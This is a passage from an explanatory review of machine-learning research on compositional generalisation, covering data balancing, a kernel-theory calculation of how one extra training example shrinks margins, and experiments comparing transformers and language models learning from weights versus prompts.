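Recent work supports the idea that the kind of data matters more than the amount. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) describes a case in which logistic regression does better when trained only on the examples far from a preliminary model's boundary than on the full dataset. By contrast, *Composition-Incremental Learning for Compositional Generalization* (2025), *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) and *Do Diffusion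 Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) all found that adding new combinations helped with unseen ones more than adding examples of the old combinations did. These three studies vary how many combinations the networks see. They do not compare a distractor value that is absent from training with one that appears only with the wrong label, so they are not failed replications of Dasgupta and colleagues.

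### What discarding data costs

The most direct drawback of discarding examples is losing the information in them. Compton and colleagues removed images, mostly of healthy patients, until both hospitals had the same rate of disease. In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had hurt performance, balancing improved on the unbalanced data 45 times, but only 33 of those balanced sets beat training on one hospital. In the 61 cases where the second hospital's data had helped, balancing made the result worse 26 times. Balancing did harm less often when they held the size of the training set constant, which suggests that the loss of data partly explains the harm.

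*Data Pruning* (2026) reports that removing examples from a large, repetitive training set, even at random, reduces a network's accuracy only slightly. Heavy pruning with methods that score each example can do disproportionate damage, because examples that were redundant in the large set become important in the small one. Deleting a whole group also removes any rare cases in it, and Feldman and Zhang found that such cases can be the only training examples that help with similar test photographs.

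Subsampling can raise accuracy for the worst group while lowering the average. In an experiment on CelebA by Chaudhuri and colleagues, it raised worst-group accuracy from 36% to 83% and lowered average accuracy from 95% to 91%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are for each group.

Balancing also requires someone to identify and label the distractor. *FairDropout* (2025) points out that such labels need expertise and can be too expensive for large datasets. The comparison table in *SAGE* (2026) indicates how much these labels matter. JTT, a method that trains a network once and then gives more weight to the examples it got wrong, reaches a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on CelebA with group labels for a validation set, but only 40.6% without them. Its average accuracy is 88.0% either way, so the difference doesn't show in the average. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations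 with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) aims to choose a balanced subset without group labels.

Where group labels are available, discarding data may not be necessary. Group DRO keeps the whole training set and focuses on whichever group currently has the highest loss. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists Group DRO's accuracy on CelebA as 88.9% for the worst group and 92.9% on average. Both figures are higher than the ones Chaudhuri and colleagues reported for subsampling, although the experiments were separate. According to Sagawa and colleagues, methods of this kind need strong regularisation and fail in networks that fit every training example. They also need examples from each group, so they cannot help with blond men if the training set has none.

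## A calculation of why one extra example weakens the answer

The explanations based on subsampling do not fully account for the harm under partial exposure. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) offers another explanation that applies to kernel models, which approximate some neural networks. In this theory, three short equations give the effect of adding one purple circle to a training set of two diamonds.

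### A table of similarities

Like the kernel regression in Farné and colleagues' task with rules and facts, these models multiply a new input's similarity to each training example by a coefficient and add up the results. Training sets the coefficients. A positive output means "dax" and a negative one means "fep".

Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two objects depends only on how many features they share. If identical objects have a similarity of 1 and objects with nothing in common have a similarity of 0, the only value left to set is *S*, the similarity of two objects that share one feature.

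| | Green diamond | Purple diamond | Purple circle | Green circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Green diamond** | 1 | *S* | 0 | *S* |
| **Purple diamond** | *S* | 1 | *S* | 0 |
| **Purple circle** | 0 | *S* | 1 | *S* |
| **Green circle** | *S* | 0 | *S* | 1 |

*S* also gives the weight of each part of the model's representation. Suppose a green diamond activates three parts: one that responds to anything green, one that responds to any diamond, and a conjunction that responds only to green diamonds. Two objects are similar to the extent that they activate the same parts. Two green objects of different shapes share only the colour part, so that part has weight *S*, as does the shape part. The three weights must add up to 1, which leaves 1 − 2*S* for the conjunction.

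At *S* = 0.5, the model represents an object only as a colour plus a shape, with no conjunction of the two. At *S* = 0, it represents only conjunctions and is therefore a look-up table. In *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, Cheng and Lippl (2026) put the weight of the conjunction at about 0.15 for a network with one layer of ReLU units, which corresponds to *S* = 0.425.

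Random layers create conjunctions even if the input has none. Lippl and Stachenfeld start with an input that lists the features separately, so that *S* = 0.5, and pass it through layers with random weights. If the layers are very wide, the similarity table keeps the same form, but *S* is lower. They prove that with ReLU units, the weight of the full conjunction approaches 1 as the number of layers grows.

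An ordinary network behaves like a kernel model, whose similarities stay fixed, when it is very wide or starts from large weights, because its weights hardly need to change. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that networks in practice are often far from this limit.

### What the model can do with a new combination

Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that a kernel model of this kind responds to any input by adding up one value for each feature value, and one for each conjunction, that it met in training. For an object in the training set, the output is

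*f* = value of its colour + value of its shape + value of its conjunction.

For a withheld combination, the last term is missing.

Each similarity in the weighted sum is itself a sum of the weights of the parts that two objects have in common, so the proof regroups the terms by part. The total for "green" then involves only the green training objects, and the total for "green circle" involves only green circles, so it is zero if training contained none.

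The model can therefore fit any labels in training, because each combination has a conjunction of its own, but it can handle new combinations only by adding. This rules out some tasks. Suppose that A and B belong to one group and D and E to another, and the model must give a positive output for two items from the same group and a negative output otherwise. If the output is a value for the item on the left plus a value for the item on the right, then

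*f*(A, B) + *f*(D, E) = *f*(A, E) + *f*(D, B),

since both sides add up the same four values. The left side should be positive and the right side negative, so the model cannot get all four pairs right if they are all new.

Naming objects by colour is not such a task, because the model would name every object in the grid correctly if it gave green a positive value, purple a negative value and everything else zero. Whether training produces those values depends on how it selects among the many sets of values that fit the training examples.

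### Solving for the two margins

Gradient descent from zero weights leads a kernel model to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit the training examples exactly. We can find this solution by solving one equation per training example, with a target of +1 for a dax and −1 for a fep.

In the zero-shot condition, which Lippl and Stachenfeld call invariance, the training set is a green diamond with coefficient *a* and a purple diamond with coefficient *b*. They share their shape, so the equations are

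*a* + *Sb* = 1
*Sa* + *b* = −1.

Adding them gives *b* = −*a*, and it follows that *a* = 1/(1 − *S*). The green circle has a similarity of *S* to the green diamond and 0 to the purple one. The output is therefore

*Sa* = *S* / (1 − *S*).

Partial exposure adds a purple circle with coefficient *c*. It shares its colour with the purple diamond and nothing with the green diamond:

*a* + *Sb* = 1
*Sa* + *b* + *Sc* = −1
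*Sb* + *c* = −1.

The green circle now has a similarity of *S* to both the green diamond and the purple circle, so its output is *S*(*a* + *c*). Adding the top and bottom equations gives *a* + *c* = −2*Sb*. Substituting this into the middle one gives *b* = −1/(1 − 2*S*²), and the output is

*S*(*a* + *c*) = 2*S*² / (1 − 2*S*²).

These outputs are also margins, where the margin is the output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. A positive margin means the answer is correct, and a larger one means the output is further from having the wrong sign. Every training example has a margin of 1.

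| *S* | Weight of the conjunction | Zero-shot margin | Partial-exposure margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Without a conjunction, the purple circle does not reduce the margin. For any *S* between 0 and 0.5, partial exposure gives the smaller margin. At *S* = 0.425, the value for the one-layer ReLU network, the margin is 0.57 with partial exposure and 0.74 without it.

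Both margins are positive, so the model names the green circle correctly in either condition. But real examples vary, and Cheng and Lippl point out that random variation in the input is more likely to change the answer when the margin is small. Suppose that differences between photographs of green circles make the output vary along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. With *S* = 0.4, the model would then be right about 91% of the time in the zero-shot condition and 83% under partial exposure.

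Adding copies of an example does not change these margins, because a second, identical purple circle only repeats an equation that the model already satisfies. The simple point score does change with the number of objects of each kind. Real photographs are never identical, so their numbers could still matter, but the calculation shows that the harm can occur without an excess of feps.

### Two reasons why the margin falls

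The same equations show how much each part of the representation contributes to the output. For *S* = 0.4 the contributions, rounded to three decimals, are:

| Part | Zero-shot | Partial exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Green | +0.667 | +0.635 |
| Purple | −0.667 | −0.753 |
| Diamond | 0 | +0.047 |
| Circle | not in training | −0.165 |
| Green diamond (conjunction) | +0.333 | +0.318 |
| Purple diamond (conjunction) | −0.333 | −0.294 |
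| Purple circle (conjunction) | not in training | −0.082 |
| **Output for the green circle** | **0.667** | **0.471** |

In the zero-shot condition, colour explains both names, yet a third of the model's answer for the green diamond comes from the conjunction. The green circle doesn't activate that conjunction, so the model's answer for it is only two thirds as strong. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak, meaning that the model learns the right rule but still stores part of each answer separately.

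The leak comes from preferring small weights. A part with weight *w* that contributes an amount *v* adds *v*²/*w* to the sum of squares. For the green diamond, with *S* = 0.4, a contribution of 1 from colour alone adds 1/0.4 = 2.5. Two thirds from colour and one third from the conjunction add only 1.11 + 0.56 = 1.67. Squaring makes one large contribution add more than several moderate ones. This is also why Raghunathan and colleagues' linear model divided its answer between two inputs when only one of them mattered.

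Partial exposure creates a second problem, called shortcut bias. Shape now predicts two of the three names, since the green diamond is a dax and the purple circle is a fep. A model could rely on shape and memorise the purple diamond as an exception. The solution with the smallest weights does this to a small extent, so "circle" gets a value of −0.165, which counts against the correct name for the green circle. This accounts for most of the drop from 0.667 to 0.471. The rest comes from a slightly smaller contribution from green.

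In this example, shortcut bias depends on the leak. If the representation has no conjunctions, the model cannot store the purple diamond as an exception, so it must give shape no influence. If the representation has conjunctions, the model can give shape a little influence and use the conjunctions to correct the resulting errors on the training set.

The theory also predicts no harm in Dasgupta and colleagues' control, whose training set included some green circles. This is because a model that fits its training set exactly gives every combination in it a margin of 1, however strong the correlation between shape and name.

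### When the distractor is easier than the label feature

Lippl and Stachenfeld's theorem still holds if colour and shape have different weights because one stands out more than the other. They do not give the margins for this case, so the following formulas extend their calculation and are not results from their paper.

Let *s* be the weight of the label feature (colour), *t* the weight of the distractor (shape) and 1 − *s* − *t* the weight of the conjunction. The equations for partial exposure become

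*a* + *tb* = 1
*ta* + *b* + *sc* = −1
*sb* + *c* = −1,

and the output for the green circle is *sa* + *tc*. Replacing *a* with 1 − *tb* and *c* with −1 − *sb* turns this into *s* − *t* − 2*stb*, and the middle equation then supplies *b*. The zero-shot and cue-conflict conditions are simpler to solve in the same way:

- Zero-shot: *s* / (1 − *t*)
- Partial exposure: *s* − *t* + 2*st*(1 − *s* + *t*) / (1 − *s*² − *t*²)
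- Cue conflict: *s* − *t*

| Colour, *s* | Shape, *t* | Conjunction | Zero-shot | Partial exposure | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.44 | +0.37 | +0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.33 | +0.14 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.17 | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −0.60 |

In the third row, adding the purple circle makes a right answer wrong. The circle's name is correct and agrees with the colour rule, but "circle" now counts against "dax" more strongly than "green" counts for it. In the fourth row, the conjunction is smaller and the answer stays correct, so a heavier distractor does not always have this effect. In the last row, shape has four times the weight of colour, but the extra example does no harm because there is no conjunction.

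Subtracting the partial-exposure margin from the zero-shot margin and simplifying gives the size of the harm:

*t*(1 − *s* − *t*)(1 + *s*² − *t*²) / [(1 − *t*)(1 − *s*² − *t*²)].

The harm is zero if either the distractor or the conjunction has no weight, and positive otherwise. This fits Dasgupta and colleagues' estimate that some exemplar bias remains when neither feature is easier to learn. The third row also matches the pattern in their film-review results, where accuracy was above chance in the zero-shot condition, below chance under partial exposure and lower still in cue conflict. This match does not test the theory, because nobody measured *s* and *t* for that network, and other values would give other patterns.

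### Why the same model benefits from wider coverage

Lippl and Stachenfeld also analysed a task called symbolic addition, in which more coverage always helps. Each input has two items, each standing for one of the nine integers from −4 to 4, so there are 81 possible pairs. The correct output is the sum of the two numbers.

The experimenter picks *p* of the numbers, which must average zero, and trains the model on every pair that contains at least one of them. If the only chosen number is 0, the training set has 17 pairs. All the test pairs are new, although the model has seen each of their numbers in each position. For a pair with numbers *v*₁ and *v*₂, the model's output is

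*f* = *m*(*v*₁ + *v*₂), with *m* = *pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*).

A perfect model would have *m* = 1. If *m* is 0.67, the model answers 4 when the correct sum is 6.

| Chosen numbers, *p* | Training pairs | *m* at *S* = 0.4 | *m* at *S* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 56 | 0.89 | 0.57 |

With one chosen number, *m* equals the zero-shot margin, because the same memorisation leak causes both. The improvement is easier to understand after rewriting the denominator:

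*m* = *pS* / (*pS* + 1 − 2*S*).

Each of the other numbers appears in *p* training pairs in a given position, so what the model learns about that number helps with all *p* pairs, while a conjunction helps with only one. As *p* grows, storing part of the answer in the conjunctions saves less, so the leak shrinks. The leak depends only on *p* and *S*, so it is the same whether the test numbers lie between the chosen ones or beyond them, although people often assume that the second case is harder.

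Returning to the coloured shapes shows why coverage can help in one case and hurt in another. Suppose that the model trains on *p* shapes, each in both green and purple, and the test is a green circle. Lippl and Stachenfeld do not treat this case, but it has a short solution. By symmetry, every green object has the same coefficient *g* and every purple object has −*g*. A green training object has a similarity of *S* to the other *p* − 1 green objects and to the purple object of the same shape, so

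*g*(1 + (*p* − 1)*S* − *S*) = 1.

The green circle has similarity *S* to each of the *p* green objects, and its output *pSg* equals *m* from the addition task. With *S* = 0.4, going from one shape to four raises the zero-shot margin from 0.67 to 0.89.

Adding a purple circle to the four-shape training set lowers the margin only to 0.82, whereas it lowers the margin from 0.67 to 0.47 when diamonds are the only other shape. A new distractor value therefore helps when it appears with both labels, because it gives the model more evidence that colour decides the name. It hurts when it appears with only one label, but less so if the training set already includes several other shapes with both labels.

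The linear model in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* also chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, but it has no conjunctions. If the labels contain no errors, it can learn the correct weights for almost all the features in its training data, including many that appear in only one example, and it then handles new combinations of them. In the paper's experiments, a network had to add three handwritten digits. A ResNet that processed each digit separately before combining the results did much better on rare combinations than one that received all three as a single image. The kernel theory would predict this difference, because processing the digits separately makes it harder to form conjunctions.

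### Tests on convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested their predictions on networks trained in the normal way on images. For the addition task, they combined two handwritten digits or two CIFAR-10 photographs into one input and assigned a number to each category of image. They repeated each experiment ten times with a new random assignment so that similarities between categories would not distort the results. They trained convolutional networks on 20,000 pairs of digits. For the photographs, they used 40,000 pairs to train ResNets and also vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to patches of an image.

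On new pairs, the networks' average outputs were too small but roughly proportional to the correct sums, as the formula predicts. The relationship was noisier for the ResNets and vision transformers, which also did not fit their training data perfectly. The outputs came closer to the correct sums when the training set included more of the chosen numbers. Whether the test numbers lay between or beyond the chosen ones made no systematic difference, except that with four chosen numbers the networks did worse on numbers beyond them.

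To change *S*, they varied the distance between the two images. A convolutional layer responds to small patches of an image, so digits close together should produce more conjunctions. Measurements inside the convolutional networks confirmed that *S* was smaller for close digits. Moving the digits apart brought the answers on new pairs closer to the correct sums. It had no systematic effect on answers for new images of familiar pairs, so the task had not simply become easier. Distance had a similar effect on ResNets and a much weaker one on vision transformers.

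Since random ReLU networks become more conjunctive with depth, the theory also suggests that deeper networks should do worse on new pairs. Convolutional networks with more fully connected layers at the end did have larger errors. Dasgupta and colleagues had found about the same exemplar bias in one layer of 16 units as in four layers of four units each, but those networks may be too small to show how depth affects larger ones.

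**A task with a misleading context.** Another task used inputs made up of a context and two features. The first feature determines whether the input belongs to category 1 or category 2 in context 1, and the second feature determines this in context 2. Each feature has six values, three for each category. In the test inputs, the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. The hardest version withholds all nine such combinations from training in both contexts.

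Withholding the test combinations makes the context informative about the category. Of the 27 combinations left in context 1, 18 belong to category 1, and of the 27 left in context 2, 18 belong to category 2. A network that uses only the context is therefore right on two thirds of the training set. It is wrong on every test input, because the correct answer is always category 2 in context 1 and category 1 in context 2.

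In the hardest version, the kernel models got either every test input right or every one wrong. They got them right only if conjunctions of two components, such as a context with one feature value, had a large weight compared with single components. When the training set lacked only four of the nine combinations, the context predicted the correct answer for 9/16 of its examples, and most kernel models generalised correctly. The image networks followed the same pattern, with accuracy above chance when training lacked one or four of the combinations and below chance when it lacked all nine.

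In the colour-and-shape grid used for partial exposure, conjunctions only store individual answers, but in this task applying the rule requires conjunctions of a context and a feature. A lower weight for conjunctions is therefore not always better. Conjunctions that include both features cannot help on new inputs, because those two feature values never appeared together in training.

### Where the theory stops matching networks

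Lippl and Stachenfeld claim only that their theory agrees qualitatively with deep networks. They estimated *S* for their convolutional networks from a kernel that approximates training at a given moment. The theory assumes that a network's similarities are fixed, but the estimated *S* changed substantially from the start to the end of training on the addition task. Networks with a higher initial *S* generally gave better answers, but not by the amounts the formula predicts.

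Some results depart from the theory more clearly. On the addition task with simple inputs instead of images, ReLU networks gave perfect answers for new pairs when the chosen numbers were −4 and 4, although the formula predicts answers that are too small. Another experiment tested 1,800 models that other researchers had trained to separate the features of simple drawings, such as shape and position. Models with a higher estimated *S* did not do better at addition. These models probably represent nearby positions similarly, which breaks the assumption that only the number of shared features matters.

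Networks that change their representations can also solve problems that these kernel models cannot. In the task with two groups of items, ReLU networks that started from very small weights learned to judge new pairs correctly, while networks that started from large weights failed. The successful networks gave identical weights to items from the same group, so a unit that had learned about one pair also responded correctly to others.

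The image experiments tested addition and the context task but not partial exposure, so the evidence that the calculation applies to Dasgupta and colleagues' networks is indirect. The calculation predicts the direction of the harm, and the kind of memorisation it relies on appears in the same types of network on other tasks.

Changing representations does not by itself prevent memorisation from interfering with a rule. In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) studied networks with a hidden layer but no nonlinear step such as ReLU, so their output is always a linear function of the input. Each example had several features in common with other examples, plus an input and an output unique to it. The shared features were enough to predict the shared outputs, but a fully connected network trained from small random weights always used the unique inputs to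 predict them too. Splitting only the outputs did not prevent this, and a network learned a purely systematic mapping only when it was divided into two separate streams, one for the shared features and one for the unique ones.

Jarvis and colleagues found a similar benefit with images of three handwritten digits. Their convolutional networks had to name each digit and identify the whole number from 1,000 possibilities. When the two tasks shared all their layers, learning the whole numbers interfered with naming the digits in new images. Networks with separate layers for each task named the digits almost perfectly. Separating the layers this way requires knowing in advance which outputs follow a reusable rule and which need memorising.

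Cheng and Lippl applied the kernel theory to a task that requires memorisation. Nine items are ranked, with item 1 at the top. The model trains only on neighbouring pairs and one exception, in which item 6 beats item 4. This creates a loop, because item 4 beats item 5 and item 5 beats item 6. The model can store the exception in a conjunction, but it also adjusts the ranks to fit it, moving items above the loop down and items below it up. If the conjunctions have a large weight, or the penalty on large weights is strong, the model wrongly predicts that item 7 beats item 3, although neither item is part of the exception.

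They then trained small pretrained language models from the Llama and Qwen families on rankings of this kind, presented as questions about sports teams or poker hands. The models were usually right about new pairs on the same side of the exception. For pairs on opposite sides, some models did well and others scored below 50%. When they trained only the final layer, strengthening the penalty on changes to it eventually pushed accuracy on items 3 and 7 below chance, as the theory had predicted.

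## The same test on transformers, in training data and in prompts

Most of the networks so far learned by changing their weights, but a transformer can also learn from examples that appear only in its input. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave transformers the partial-exposure test with the examples in the training data and with the examples in the prompt, and got opposite results.

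Learning in weights is ordinary training by gradient descent. In learning in context, the weights stay fixed and the examples are part of the input, as when a user gives a language model a few solved problems and then a new one. Lake and Baroni's meta-learning network also learned in context, because it read its study examples along with each new instruction. Anyone who wants a model to use new information has to choose between training it further (fine-tuning) and putting the information in the prompt.

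### Stimuli made of 64 numbers

Each stimulus in the main experiment is a list of 64 numbers, made of two halves of 32. Each half is a feature with ten possible values, which Chan and colleagues call classes. Each value has a fixed centre of 32 numbers, and adding random noise to the centre gives 100 different instances. The two halves have the same length and are generated in the same way, so neither is easier to learn.

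The network reads 12 stimuli, each followed by its label, and must then predict the label of a thirteenth, the query. In terms of the coloured shapes, the labelled examples include purple diamonds, purple circles and green diamonds, and the test query is a green circle. Green diamonds appear twice as often as each purple combination to keep the labels balanced. The stimuli with a third label have nothing in common with the others. A network that guessed at random would sometimes choose the third label, while one that compared the query with the examples would choose only between the other two.

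| Where the labelled examples were | Earlier practice | Label chosen for the green circle |
|---|---|---|
| In the training data | None | Always green's label |
| In the context | Sequences that either strategy can solve | Green's and purple's labels equally often |
| In the context | Sequences that require the rule | Always green's label |

In the test of generalisation from weights, each combination kept the same label throughout training, and the 12 examples before each query were random and didn't help. The networks had 12 layers and trained for 200,000 steps. In all ten training runs, the network followed the rule completely.

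**From context.** Chan and colleagues first trained the networks to use their context. Each practice sequence contained four examples of each of three randomly chosen combinations, with random labels, and a query drawn from one of the three. Because the labels changed between sequences, the networks could not store them in their weights. The test sequence contained two purple diamonds, two purple circles, four green diamonds and four examples of the third label. The networks split their answers evenly between green's label and purple's label, which Chan and colleagues interpret as exemplar-based.

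A learner that added up the points would favour green's label in this sequence, because the green circle shares its colour with four examples and its shape with only two. An even split instead fits a learner that looks only at the closest example of each label. Chan and colleagues found the same pattern when they did not repeat the green diamonds.

They argue that the practice did not favour either strategy, since a rule and a comparison both solve every practice sequence. But each practice query had four close matches in its context, so the network never had to handle a query without a match, and it could compare whole stimuli without having to ignore any feature. The even split may therefore be due as much to the practice as to transformers in general.

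The third experiment tested how networks generalise from examples in context after practice with the rule. The practice sequences had the same form as the test, and the correct answer always followed the rule. Networks then followed the rule on sequences they had not trained on. As with Lake and Baroni's method, practice on similar tasks changed how the network used new examples. However, in the sequences Chan and colleagues describe, the first half of a stimulus always determines its label. A network could therefore succeed by learning to compare first halves, without working out from each context which half mattered.

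None of these experiments included a zero-shot condition, so they do not measure whether seeing purple circles lowered accuracy. Seeing them cannot have lowered accuracy in the weights experiment, because accuracy under partial exposure was perfect. The even split in the in-context experiment would correspond to an exemplar bias of 0.5 if the same networks had perfect accuracy without the purple circles.

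### Why training produced the rule here

Dasgupta and colleagues found that the distractor influenced the answers of small feedforward networks, an LSTM and ResNets after ordinary training. Chan and colleagues used nearly the same test and found no such influence, and they do not explain the difference.

The kernel calculation suggests one possible explanation, though neither team tested it. In the formulas derived from Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory, partial exposure shrinks the margin but leaves it positive when the two features are equally strong. In the earlier example with *S* = 0.4, the model was right about 83% of the time when its output had a standard deviation of 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.15, it would be right about 99.9% of the time. Its accuracy would then look like that of a rule-based learner, even though the purple circles had shrunk its margin.

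The 64-number stimuli were probably much less noisy than the points on a plane, where the centres of neighbouring clouds were six standard deviations apart. Chan and colleagues give the noise a scale of 0.1 but do not report the distance between centres. If 0.1 is the variance of each number, the standard deviation is about 0.32. If two centres typically differ by 1 in each of their 32 numbers, they are √32 ≈ 5.7 apart, or about 18 standard deviations.

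The same reasoning would explain the earlier results. The points on a plane were noisier, the film reviews had a much easier distractor, and photographs of faces vary a lot.

There are several other possible explanations:

- **Architecture.** Transformers may favour rules more than the earlier networks did.
- **Number of classes.** Each feature had ten possible values instead of two, and there were three labels. In the kernel calculation the third label makes no difference, because its examples share nothing with the others, but that may not hold in a transformer.
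- **Amount of training.** With 32 sequences per step, each network answered 6.4 million training queries. The experiment on the plane used a few hundred points.
- **Irrelevant context.** Every training query came with 12 unhelpful examples, so the network had to learn to ignore much of its input.

The kernel theory also assumes that the similarities between stimuli stay fixed during training, which is unlikely in a 12-layer transformer trained for this long. Training the earlier networks on the 64-number stimuli would help separate the effects of architecture from those of data. Recording the margin by which a network preferred its answer, as well as the answer itself, would show whether partial exposure had reduced that margin.

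Architecture alone is probably not enough, because transformers do not always learn a rule in their weights. In *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, Ootani (2026) trained networks with only 6,000 to 10,000 weights to answer questions about two objects, one on the left and one on the right, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes. Training included questions about the shape of the left object and the colour of the right one, but never about the shape of the right one. On the withheld question, the trained networks scored at or below chance, although the input always contained the answer. Making them about 25 times larger did not help.

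Ootani then moved a small fraction of the withheld questions into training. Networks learned from these more easily when the objects' features were easy to read from the input. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower with the hardest format to read than with the easiest. This supports the idea that clear features help, but the networks were tiny and the task had no distractor of the kind used in partial exposure.

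### Colour and shape words in a prompt

Chan and colleagues also tested a language model with 70 billion parameters (weights), trained on text from the web. They described objects in words and used made-up names as labels. In the example prompts below, the query is a blue triangle.

| Prompt | Statements, each repeated six times in shuffled order | Rule-based answer |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A red triangle is hib; a blue square is fep | Either |
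| Colour decides | The same, plus: a red square is hib | fep |
| Shape decides | The same, plus: a red square is fep | hib |

The cue-conflict condition is needed as a control because a language model may already be biased towards one feature. The 70-billion-parameter model was biased towards colour, whereas people learning new names tend to favour shape.

The extra red square shares neither colour nor shape with the blue triangle, so a learner that only counts shared values should answer as it did in the control. A rule-based learner, however, should rely more on the feature that now decides the name. Chan and colleagues measured "rule-ness" as the increase over the control in the share of answers that follow the deciding feature. The rule's answer was always the rarer name here, so a tendency to repeat the more common name would have lowered the measure.

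Rule-ness was positive for both colour and shape, so Chan and colleagues describe the model as partially rule-based. Rule-ness was lower in a model with 7 billion parameters and close to zero in one with 1 billion. They show these differences in a chart without exact values, on a scale that ends at about 0.3. They averaged the results over four wordings of the descriptions, which all gave the same pattern.

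The models sometimes answered with a word that was not in the prompt, more often when the object described in the query was also missing from the prompt. Chan and colleagues suggest this may be a mutual exclusivity bias, a tendency to give new things new names. If so, the models sometimes treated a withheld combination as a new kind of object.

Chan and colleagues did not find the effect of size in the small transformers, which remained exemplar-based in context even with more layers, attention heads (the parts that decide which earlier items to use) or classes. They propose that language contains rule-like structure that only large models pick up. The practice experiment shows that training data can make a transformer follow rules in context, but it does not show that ordinary text did this in the language models. The comparison also covers only three sizes of model from 2022, so it is not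 evidence about today's systems.

A model can also get a positive rule-ness score without using a rule. Suppose it compares the query with the average of the examples for each name. When colour decides the name, the hib examples are all red, half of them triangles and half squares, so a blue triangle scores half a point against their average. It scores a full point against the fep examples, which are all blue. In the control, both names score one point. Adding the red square therefore moves the model towards the rule's answer, even though it compares examples across all features.

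### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

Later studies addressed the wider question of whether pretrained language models generalise differently when they are given the same information through fine-tuning or through the prompt. These studies did not use partial exposure.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. One dataset describes invented celebrities. For some of them, the name always comes before the description in training. In the test, the model is given the description and has to identify the name by scoring four options, so chance accuracy is 25%.

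Accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning, but near 100% when the whole dataset was in the prompt. The fine-tuned model did worse than chance because it always chose names that had come at the end of a training sentence, whatever the description. It had learned which names usually serve as answers, a pattern that was irrelevant to the task and made it less likely to choose the correct names.

Prompting had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning for reversed comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Its advantage was larger for syllogisms, where the model has to combine two statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". A richer dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, based on real ones but with made-up words in place of the real words. Prompting still did better overall on this dataset, but it barely helped when the data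 gave only a category's parent category. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals in this dataset, perhaps because the model could also work out the answer from related facts.

Lampinen and colleagues largely removed the disadvantage of fine-tuning. They asked a language model to write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training statements, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on the celebrity test rose to about the level of prompting. The extra sentences contained no new facts, but they put the facts in forms the original training set lacked.

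In a preliminary experiment, the model had to transform mathematical expressions using invented rules. For instance, *b*ˣ becomes *x*ᵇ, "sin" becomes "meep", and a product *u* × *v* becomes *v* × *u* + *du* × *dv*, where *du* and *dv* are the transformed versions of *u* and *v*. Some combinations of rules appeared only in the test. Training might include exponentials multiplied by polynomials and logarithms multiplied by trigonometric functions, while the test used exponentials multiplied by logarithms.

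Prompting did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, and fine-tuning improved as the number grew. Scores on withheld combinations were very similar to scores on new examples of familiar ones. However, the scores measured text overlap with the correct answer, so partly correct answers earned credit. The task also resembles SCAN more than it resembles partial exposure, because every part of an expression matters, so there is no distractor to ignore.

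In these tests, information in the prompt generalised more flexibly than information in the weights, the reverse of Chan and colleagues' result with small transformers. Both results can hold if the way a model uses its context depends on its earlier training. Chan and colleagues' transformers were trained on only one narrow task, whereas Gemini was trained on a huge range of text. Model size may also matter, since a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms.

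*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) found no general advantage for prompting. The researchers taught artificial languages to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. A grammar generates the valid strings of each language, and a single edit to a valid string can make it invalid. The test measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a valid string than to an invalid one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

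Every model scored above 0.99 when fine-tuned on enough examples, such as 512. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, average scores for model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen. With the same number of examples, fine-tuning did better than prompting in most models, though prompting did nearly as well in three models of about 7 billion parameters.

Ghosh and colleagues then changed one to five rules of the grammar and tested the models on the new languages without further teaching. The two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original. The reversal tests measure a different kind of generalisation, because their answers follow logically from the training data, whereas a changed grammar does not follow from the old one.

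Learning from prompts also depended more on the symbols. Models learned worst from the prompt when the same grammar used symbols they had barely seen in pretraining. A model that had worked out the grammar should not depend so much on the choice of symbols, although it may also have trouble telling rare symbols apart. Larger or newer models were not always better. Mistral-7B learned more from prompts than Mistral-12B, and Llama-2-7B more than Llama-3.1-8B, so the steady improvement that Chan and colleagues saw over three sizes does not hold in general.

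### Rules or examples in later language models

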